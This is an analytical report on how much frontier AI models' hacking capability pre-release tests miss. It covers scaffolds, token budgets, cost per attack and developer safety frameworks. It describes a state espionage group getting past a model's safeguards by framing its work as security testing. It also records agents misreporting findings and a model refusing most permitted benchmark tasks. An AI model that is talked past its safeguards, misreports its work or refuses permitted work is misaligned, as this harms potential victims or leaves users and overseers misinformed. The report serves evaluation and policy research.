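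- Both runs use the same saved version of the model. If the developer has retired it, the researchers should say that the comparison is between two models.
- Both use the same version of every task and the same scoring rules, including the rule for cheating. If the researchers remove a faulty task, they remove it from both scores.
- The researchers choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another, preferably with some changes to the format. Repeated runs show how much of the difference could be chance.
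- They state the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, and any feedback the agent received. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) shows why the scaffold belongs on this list too: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.
- They read the transcripts of both successes and failures, with help from a monitoring model if there are too many to read by hand.

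Cutting off the internet during a test prevents agents from looking up answers, but it also removes resources that a real attacker would have. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for hacking tests that lets agents install software and visit approved sites but not search the rest of the web.

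## How much capability do pre-release tests typically miss?

Few before-and-after comparisons meet all of these conditions. Among those that at least keep the model the same, the later result ranges from no better than the first to more than 60 percentage points higher. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget improved results about as much as 8 to 13 months of progress between models. But most of these comparisons started from a plain agent or a small budget, so they are better evidence of what a limited test misses than of what a thorough pre-release assessment misses.

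### Converting a gap into months

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but they mean different things on different tests. A model that already scores 92% can gain at most 8 points, however good the next scaffold is. Months of progress are easier to compare. The idea is to ask how long it would take for new models to bring the same improvement:

months = log₂(later time horizon ÷ earlier time horizon) × months per doubling

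AISI estimated that the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with large token budgets, which would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months and the gap to about 8 months.

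The two answers are to different questions. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, a tester would have to wait about 13 months for a new model to score 14 hours. With a fixed budget of 50 million, the tester would have to look back about 8 months to find leading models that scored only 2 hours.

These conversions are arithmetic on AISI's figures, not AISI's own estimates. They assume that horizons grow at a steady rate and that both horizons are accurate, though the 14-hour figure is less certain. The 8-month answer also applies the steeper trend, which AISI measured on models from a single year, to a doubling time that goes back to late 2024.

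The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI reports that leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the longer answer 12 to 14 months. But in November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would make the same gap equal to 22 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the 4.7-month trend, so the gap may now equal less than 13 months.

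A second set of tests gives a similar result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 291-task study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. Raising the token budget from 2 million to 10 million increased the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus measured.

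For comparison, AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. A test with a tight token budget can therefore underestimate a model's ability by about as much as the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Months work when evaluators have tracked a time horizon over several generations of models. For other tests, Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a prompt, tool or other enhancement:

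compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement.

Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a model's score on some test, and a scaffold adds 15 points. Matching the scaffold would take three doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2³ = 8. If each doubling added only 1 point, the same 15-point improvement would have a compute-equivalent gain of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. A very large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean only that extra training does little to raise scores on that test.

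Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains in 2023 from other researchers' results, without running experiments of their own. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where it was largest or best measured |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | A set of language tasks (about 2 on two other tests) |
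| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 | Mathematics word problems |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 | Programming |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | More than 26 | Mathematics word problems |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | Mathematics and factual questions (none on translation) |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. Toolformer's gain doesn't count towards the elicitation gap, because it came from fine-tuning.

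Some of the estimates rest on very little data. On one set of questions, the searching agent beat ReAct by 39 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with roughly ten times the training compute, so the agent's gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it extends a line through only two points. They also suspect that gains do not multiply, so two techniques that are each equivalent to 10 times the training compute would probably give much less than 100 times together.

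*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a more recent estimate. It compared OpenAI's o1 and its successors with GPT-4o, and newer versions of Claude Sonnet with an older one. The compute-equivalent gain on mathematics and science tests was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement.

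Most of this is not an elicitation gap, because o1 had extra training. For Claude, Epoch AI partly separated the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of √10, or about 3. A tester who left extended thinking off would have missed the factor of 3 from longer thinking, although that thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

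A compute-equivalent gain can also be converted roughly into months of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, a gain of 3 times equals about six months of progress. Across the plausible range, it equals anywhere from under four months to more than a year and a half. Companies also train on more compute each year, which would shorten these times.

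A given technique may not have a single correct figure for its gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a gain of 2 as reaching the same performance with half the compute, while Davidson and colleagues ask how much extra compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one. The two definitions agree only if the technique helps equally at every scale, and some improvements clearly don't. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design, and this grew to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold.

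### Estimates that testers later revised

The most direct evidence would be a developer or institute raising its own published estimate for a released model. METR did this in January 2026, raising its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

The increase in Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was only 11%, or less than three weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR reported with it. It came from a larger set of tasks and new testing software rather than from an attempt to get more out of the model. It was also far smaller than the uncertainty, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper end of the plausible range at 2.3 times the estimate. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had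 lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's estimate to about 4 hours 16 minutes, which is below its estimate before the 11% increase.

RAND's results changed much more. In an earlier study, RAND gave people up to eight hours to solve hacking exercises with help from August 2025 chatbots, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every exercise in under an hour with simple prompts, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. The model, the scaffold and the human's role all changed between the studies, so the results don't show how well the 2025 models would have done in Claude Code.

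A developer that was cautious to begin with may also not need to revise its position. OpenAI's safety documentation, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company treated that model as High capability in hacking without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. Lyptus found that the model's horizon more than tripled with a larger budget, which doesn't contradict that classification. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concluded that the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex could not yet carry out full multi-stage attacks, but that finding its upper limit might take other scaffolds and more elicitation.

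### Before-and-after cases

The table lists the main comparisons. "Weak" means the first setup lacked tools or had obvious faults, and "sound" means an experienced evaluator had a working agent. One new case comes from *Beyond Success Rate*, which replayed DeepSeek v4 Flash's runs on the Cybench hacking tasks as if they had stopped after $0.80 of spending instead of $2.10.

| Case | Before | After | Same model? | First test |
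|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime, buffer overflow, one attempt | 2% | 71% | Yes | Weak |
| GPT-4o in Palisade's agent, InterCode-CTF | 30% | 92% | Yes | Weak academic baseline |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo, simulated networks | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 | Yes, with expert-written code added | Academic, with a carefully written prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 55.8% | 83.7% | Yes | Plain agent, reasoning off |
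| GPT-4 in METR's improved agent | 30% | 38% | Yes | Sound |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from ReAct to Claude Code | – | No clear change | Yes | Sound |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, Cybench | 76.1% | 86.4% | Yes | Sound, lower spending cap |
| Claude Opus 4.6, steps of "The Last Ones" | 31% | 50% | Yes | Sound, small budget |
| Leading models, AISI's 80% time horizon | 2 hours | 14 hours | Yes | Sound, deliberately small budget |
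| GPT-5.3-Codex, Lyptus's 50% time horizon | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours | Yes | Sound, small budget |
| Claude Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No, newer snapshot | Serious pre-release test |
| InterCode-CTF, Gemini 1.0 to GPT-4o and o1-preview | 29% | 95% | No | Developer's own test |
| RAND's harder exercises | Almost none solved | All solved | No | People using chatbots |

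The same model gained 62 to 69 points when the first setup was weak. A different scaffold added at most 8 points when METR already had a sound agent, and neither of METR's results was statistically significant. Larger budgets added 10 to 19 points to scores, or made the time horizon about three to seven times as long. An experienced tester today therefore seems more likely to miss ability because the budget was too small than because the scaffold was too plain. The GAIA result is the main evidence against this, though the true gain may be only half as large.

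None of the same-model rows starts from the full assessment a developer uses to decide on a release. AISI, for example, gives models far more than 2.5 million tokens to find out what they can do, so the sevenfold increase is probably larger than any AISI itself would miss. The Mythos Preview row comes closest to a real pre-release test, but the model changed between measurements.

The table also leaves out gains from fewer refusals, which can be larger than any it lists. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 90.6% of attempts, though it solved all the others.

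### Why there is no typical figure

The gap depends on the domain and on how the developer trained the model, so averaging the table would not give a useful number. Larger budgets helped much more in mathematics than in medicine. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compared DeepSeek V4 models as plain chatbots and in a basic coding agent. The agent made almost no difference for the preview versions but clearly improved results for the final versions, which had much more training as coding agents. Testing only the chatbots would therefore have missed a good deal more capability in the final versions than in the previews.

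How much pre-release tests miss also depends on who writes the scaffolds used later. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds that a weaker model wrote for itself helped, but those written by stronger models helped much more. If that holds for other tasks, the gap between an old model's pre-release estimate and what it can do could widen each time a better model appears that can write scaffolds for it.

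Published gaps also tend to be larger than typical ones. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose tests that make their technique look good, and are more likely to publish a comparison with extra training compute when it favours their technique. Suppose many teams try to improve an agent, and their true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10. If teams publish only gains above 15 points, about one team in six will publish, and the published gains will average about 20 points, four times the average across all teams.

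Some researchers do publish disappointing results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* found that adding search procedures or teams of workers to a basic coding agent helped strong models little and often made them worse. Secrecy creates a bias in the other direction, because a criminal group or intelligence agency that finds a much better way to use a model has every reason to hide it. Nobody knows which bias is larger for dangerous abilities.

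### How far academic papers lag behind

Many of the weak baselines come from academic research, which often tests old models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in a 2026 audit of papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

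The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap to the frontier grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing a current model, so this lower figure may not apply to the other papers.

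About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, so readers could easily miss the lag. However, Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and a conclusion based on an old model may still hold for new ones.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small weaknesses in a test can compound. If nine settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserve 95% of a model's performance, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures 39%. They acknowledge that this calculation is a simplification because it assumes the losses are independent, whereas a good scaffold can partly make up for a poor prompt.

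A developer testing its own unreleased model is not testing an outdated one, but it can still use weak settings. The 10.45-point lag is therefore not an estimate of what pre-release tests miss, and adding it to the gaps in the table would mix two different errors.

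## What does the extra performance cost, and who has obtained it?

Larger budgets raised scores even for testers who already had a sound agent. Who else can get the same improvement depends largely on how much those budgets cost.

### The price of a run

AISI's hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for most harder ones, but the average approached $100 for a few of the hardest.

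In July 2026, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of the four models finished "The Last Ones", so these prices are for incomplete attacks. The later break-ins on the better-defended Zero Energy range typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

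Some published figures are much higher. One widely repeated estimate is $12,500 per range attempt by Claude Mythos Preview. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate prices all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes. But an agent rereads its history at every turn, so most of its tokens are text it reads, which had a list price of $25 per million. Providers often charge even less for text they have recently processed.

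### The price of a success

An attacker also pays for failed runs, so the cost per success is a more useful figure. It falls and then rises as the budget grows.

Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task, stopping each one when it succeeds. Two attempts succeed after 5 million tokens, 18 more after 10 million, 20 more after 20 million and 10 more after 50 million. The cap on each attempt then has this effect:

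| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2 | $100 | $50.00 |
| 10 million tokens | 20 | $198 | $9.90 |
| 20 million tokens | 40 | $358 | $8.95 |
| 50 million tokens | 50 | $718 | $14.36 |

With the highest cap, $500 of the $718 goes to the 50 runs that never succeed. The last successes also cost more than the average, since raising the cap from 20 million to 50 million tokens adds ten successes for $360, or $36 each.

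*Beyond Success Rate* gives enough data to make the same calculation for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench. Raising the spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the total cost from $30.43 to $48.88 and the number of successes from about 89 to 101 out of 117. The average cost per success rose from 34 to 48 cents, but each additional success cost about $1.50. (The paper reports $1.03 and $1.45 per solved challenge, three times as much, apparently because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round.) GPT-5.5 succeeded more often, at 39 cents per success, and used about 21 tool calls per attempt, compared with 145 for DeepSeek.

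In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models from 2025 solved nine of ten challenges based on real security flaws. Each success cost under $1 for six of the challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three. Rewards for the original flaws, where there were any, ranged from $2,000 to $27,500. When agents had to search a whole domain instead of a single site, they found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

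Wiz Research and Irregular point out that cost per success leaves out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it. Human labour can matter a great deal. In one real investigation, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how an intruder had got in. A person then worked it out in about five minutes.

Benchmarks also guarantee that there is something to find. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* describes an Anthropic experiment in which GPT-5 examined 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Each examination cost about $1.22, but GPT-5 found new exploitable flaws in only two contracts, so each success cost $1,738.

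An attack is profitable on average if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost of an attempt. The two flaws were worth about $1,847 each in simulation, so the expected takings per contract were

(2 ÷ 2,849) × $1,847 ≈ $1.30

This is only 8 cents more than the cost, but it supports the argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that attackers can profit even at very low success rates if they can make enough cheap attempts.

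### What $36 of computing can add

Wei and colleagues, in a study led from Princeton University, asked how much attackers could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no help from experts or stronger models. They used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters in an existing hacking scaffold, and tried five methods:

- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more turns in each attempt;
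- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on records of its own successes;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow and keeping the version that did best on practice tasks.

Researchers used 54 InterCode-CTF tasks for practice and 36 others for the test. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 turns. The best method used eight hours on an H100, a chip used in AI data centres, and raised the score to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The computing cost less than $36.

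Rewriting the prompt worked best. It did better than repeating the attempts and needed only one extra reply from the model each time. But part of the gain came from having several attempts, since the baseline allowed only one.

Those extra attempts are possible only if the attacker can reset or copy the target. Otherwise, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign can help, but both usually need more compute, because the attacker must collect practice tasks and test each new version. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for the two kinds of target.

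Fine-tuning on just 33 successful records improved results on new tasks. Training for longer made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of making many of them.

A 40% gain on 36 tasks means only about eight more tasks solved, and the tasks were written for high-school students. The $36 excludes the researchers' time. The result is good evidence that a little compute can greatly improve a weak agent, but weaker evidence of how much the same spending would improve a strong one.

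### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows what a much larger budget can achieve against HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had been a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental, and no deployed system relied on it.

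Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and verified a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 in API charges. It reduced the estimated work of breaking a small version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. They mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The scaffold resembled Claude Code and let several agents exchange messages, run calculations and read published research. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

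Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the attack as an extension of well-known tools that involves no fundamentally new mathematics. A large budget helps with this kind of work because it lets agents try many combinations of known ideas and drop the ones that fail.

Anthropic spent a similar sum on an attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model repeatedly concluded that no improvement was possible. A researcher then told it that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting". The model responded by rewriting its own scaffold to search for new ideas. It later worked for three days with only three more substantive prompts, none of which contained cryptography.

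The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack took much less expertise and effort to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

Neither project measured an elicitation gap, because Anthropic gives no earlier score for the model on the same problems. The $100,000 excludes salaries and any projects that found nothing, so it isn't a cost per success. The work also required access to Mythos Preview, which was restricted.

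### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that ran largely on Claude Code and was detected that September. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that took the agent one to four hours.

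The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, but built its own scaffold to connect them to Claude, divide the work among several agents and track progress over several days. Building the scaffold mainly took skill in combining existing tools rather than inventing new attacks. The group also bypassed safeguards by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing, so better elicitation explains only part of its success.

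The agents sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check their claims. Anthropic does not say what the campaign cost, and could see only the group's use of Claude. The case shows that a skilled group could automate much of a real operation with a model available in 2025, but not how much the scaffold improved the model's performance.

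In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with other attackers. They gave a risk score out of 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The espionage group scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many attack techniques as it did (30). Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to its scaffold. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the score. However, Anthropic devised the score itself, and it measures how concerning an account's activity is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

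### Who can obtain which gains

These cases suggest a rough ranking of users by what they can add to a model:

| User | Gains within reach | Known costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individual | A ready-made agent, a larger budget, more attempts | Usually under $100 per run | Sperisen and colleagues' hacking exercises |
| Skilled individual or small team | A custom scaffold, tools fitted to the target, fine-tuning of open models | $36 of computing in one study, plus labour | Wei and colleagues' agent |
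| Well-funded organisation | Very long runs by many agents, with staff to check the results | About $100,000 per project | The HAWK attack |
| State | All of these, against many targets at once | Not known | The 2025 espionage campaign |

Unskilled users can already do a lot with a ready-made agent. With simple prompts, Claude Code solved all of Sperisen and colleagues' exercises for under $20 in total. A user would still need to know how to install the program, and the exercises had no active defenders.

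Attackers can also get around a lack of skill or money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone can now download programs that reproduce much of the 2025 campaign's scaffold. Some attackers avoid paying for computing by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. One political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals. In the cases it describes, which it selected as its most notable, individuals and small groups ran operations that would recently have needed many skilled people. One group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. But one of those students had interned at a security company, and an activist in Anthropic's cases built a custom scanning tool, so neither was a typical unskilled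 user.

### How falling prices move these lines

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of tokens fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Models also improved over that period, so the price of a given level of performance is more informative. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

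If the same rate applied to cryptography, a project that cost $100,000 in 2026 would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year later and $1,000 to $4,000 after two years. A small team could afford it after one year, and many individuals could after two. This extrapolation is speculative, because prices may fall more slowly for work this difficult.

AISI's hacking tests show a similar drop in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. These figures are based on advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. Overall, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. Users can often remove open-weight models' safeguards easily, so developers cannot limit the gains to approved customers.

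Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Well-funded users may therefore keep their lead even as last year's best results become affordable to others. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance on both small and large budgets, to show what attackers with different levels of funding could do.

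Cheaper tokens help less when an attacker has only one try at a target or cannot tell whether an agent's findings are real. They would have reduced the cost of the AES project, but they would have shortened the month of checking only if the researchers had trusted a model to do it.

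## What are pre-release tests required to do, and where do they stop short?

Anyone with a modest budget can now download a good agent and pay for a long run, so a pre-release test is a useful guide only if the testers try about as hard as later users will. Developers make promises about testing effort in their safety frameworks, and rules in Europe and California add some requirements. Most of these promises and rules are worded so generally that two testers could follow them and still report very different scores.

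### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current form on July 8. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets European and Californian rules. These are the main commitments on testing:

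| Developer | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | Assumed attacker | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the risk, with no techniques named | No fixed margin | From individuals to state-backed teams, depending on the danger | A risk report on all public models every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Strongest settings, best available scaffolds, almost no refusals | "Appropriate" margins of no stated size | The high end of what misusers are likely to manage | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
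| Google | "Appropriate" scaffolds and inference compute | Alert thresholds that should trip before a model reaches a critical level | Outsiders who may try much harder than Google | New assessments mainly for versions with materially greater abilities |

None of these commitments sets a token budget, a number of attempts or a minimum testing time.

As written, OpenAI's rule is the most demanding. Its testers should approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of the model, and should fine-tune it if the company plans to release the weights. But OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Testers are expected to use the best scaffolds that exist at the time, so the safety margin has to cover any that people write later. As an example of such a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, as having crossed a threshold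 when it could not rule that out.

Google concedes that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, so it also counts its own progress as evidence. This is reasonable, but the evidence may appear only after a model has begun to speed up the research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

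Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below each threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more training. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because specific methods go out of date and nobody could confidently predict how large a buffer should be.

The next versions kept a general rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to show that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get seriously useful results. Testers had to include models without safety training and consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts could add. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. A February 2026 rewrite replaced this system, and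 the current policy has no rule on elicitation. None of its four danger thresholds specifically covers hacking, where the evidence for large elicitation gaps is strongest.

Anthropic had good reason to distrust its old numbers, since some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 could each have used up the whole buffer. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company spent 1% of its compute on elicitation than whether it made a significant effort. Anthropic now relies more on publishing its reasoning and inviting criticism. It must get an outside review only if a report on a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

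### What the law adds

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) hosts a company framework that appears to follow the code's structure. The framework calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, "appropriate safety margins", and both light and full evaluations at set points during development and deployment. A "state-of-the-art" standard rises as techniques improve, but it is hard to enforce because a competitor may be keeping the best technique secret.

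OpenAI says it will update its risk report for a model under the EU's rules if it has reason to think the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Its examples are further training, new uses or connections within its own systems, and a serious incident. It also reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed.

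That exception is ambiguous. If "capabilities" means what people can get the model to do, a much better scaffold from an outside programmer would justify an update. If it means what the model learned in training, the scaffold would not justify one, and the report would go out of date without breaking any rule. Another exception applies when OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though users may keep using the old one.

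The legal duties also depend partly on a model's training compute, but users can add inference compute later. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on a set of hard science questions. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the larger models' score (1.6 million versus 111,300). The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. A model below a legal threshold can therefore sometimes perform like one above it. But gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period the post examined, and a larger model benefited more from them on harder tasks. Training compute is still a useful way to decide which models to test if lawmakers set the threshold low enough to allow for extra inference compute.

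American federal standards are less settled. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would evaluate models under voluntary agreements, but it was unclear what testing standards it would use. As of July, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy can keep test answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the testers tried. A standard that named particular benchmarks could quickly become useless. The co-founder of one security firm said the firm's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

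### Ten days with o1

Short tests can miss some of what a model can do, as METR found with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. METR had about ten days with the models. A small amount of work on the scaffold improved results substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed good at reasoning and planning. METR therefore could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

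Ten days may be enough to run a finished set of tests, but scaffolds built for earlier models probably did not suit o1, which belonged to a new kind of model that reasoned at length before answering. Testers had to run the model, read its failures, change the scaffold and run it again. If this process takes weeks for a new kind of model, the warning may come after the release.

Two years later, METR had about as little time with Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on Anthropic's material, so Anthropic did most of the elicitation itself.

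Developers have more time with their models, but they can still miss simple techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated a model was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation, and it doubled the interval between rounds to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

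In 2026, developers' classifications often depended on judgement as well as scores. Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's work, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It classified Opus 5.5 in chemistry and biology largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI at first said only that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, but after further evaluations it concluded on September 1 that Astra did. Pre-release testing should work this way, because the further evaluations changed the classification while OpenAI could still strengthen the safeguards.

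### Why testers find less than users do

Skilled people and time probably limit a large developer's testing more than money does. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per run, and repeating this with ten different scaffolds would cost about $35,500. But someone has to read the logs and work out what went wrong. Trials with human participants take even longer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, which is longer than many testers have with a model before release.

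A model also has far fewer testers than users. Suppose one in a thousand people who try to improve an agent would find a particular trick. A team of 20 testers would have a 2% chance of finding it, while 10,000 users would almost certainly find it. Even if each tester were ten times as likely as a user to find it, the team's chance would be only 18%. These figures assume that everyone searches independently. Real testers share ideas, but a small team can't try everything that a large public will.

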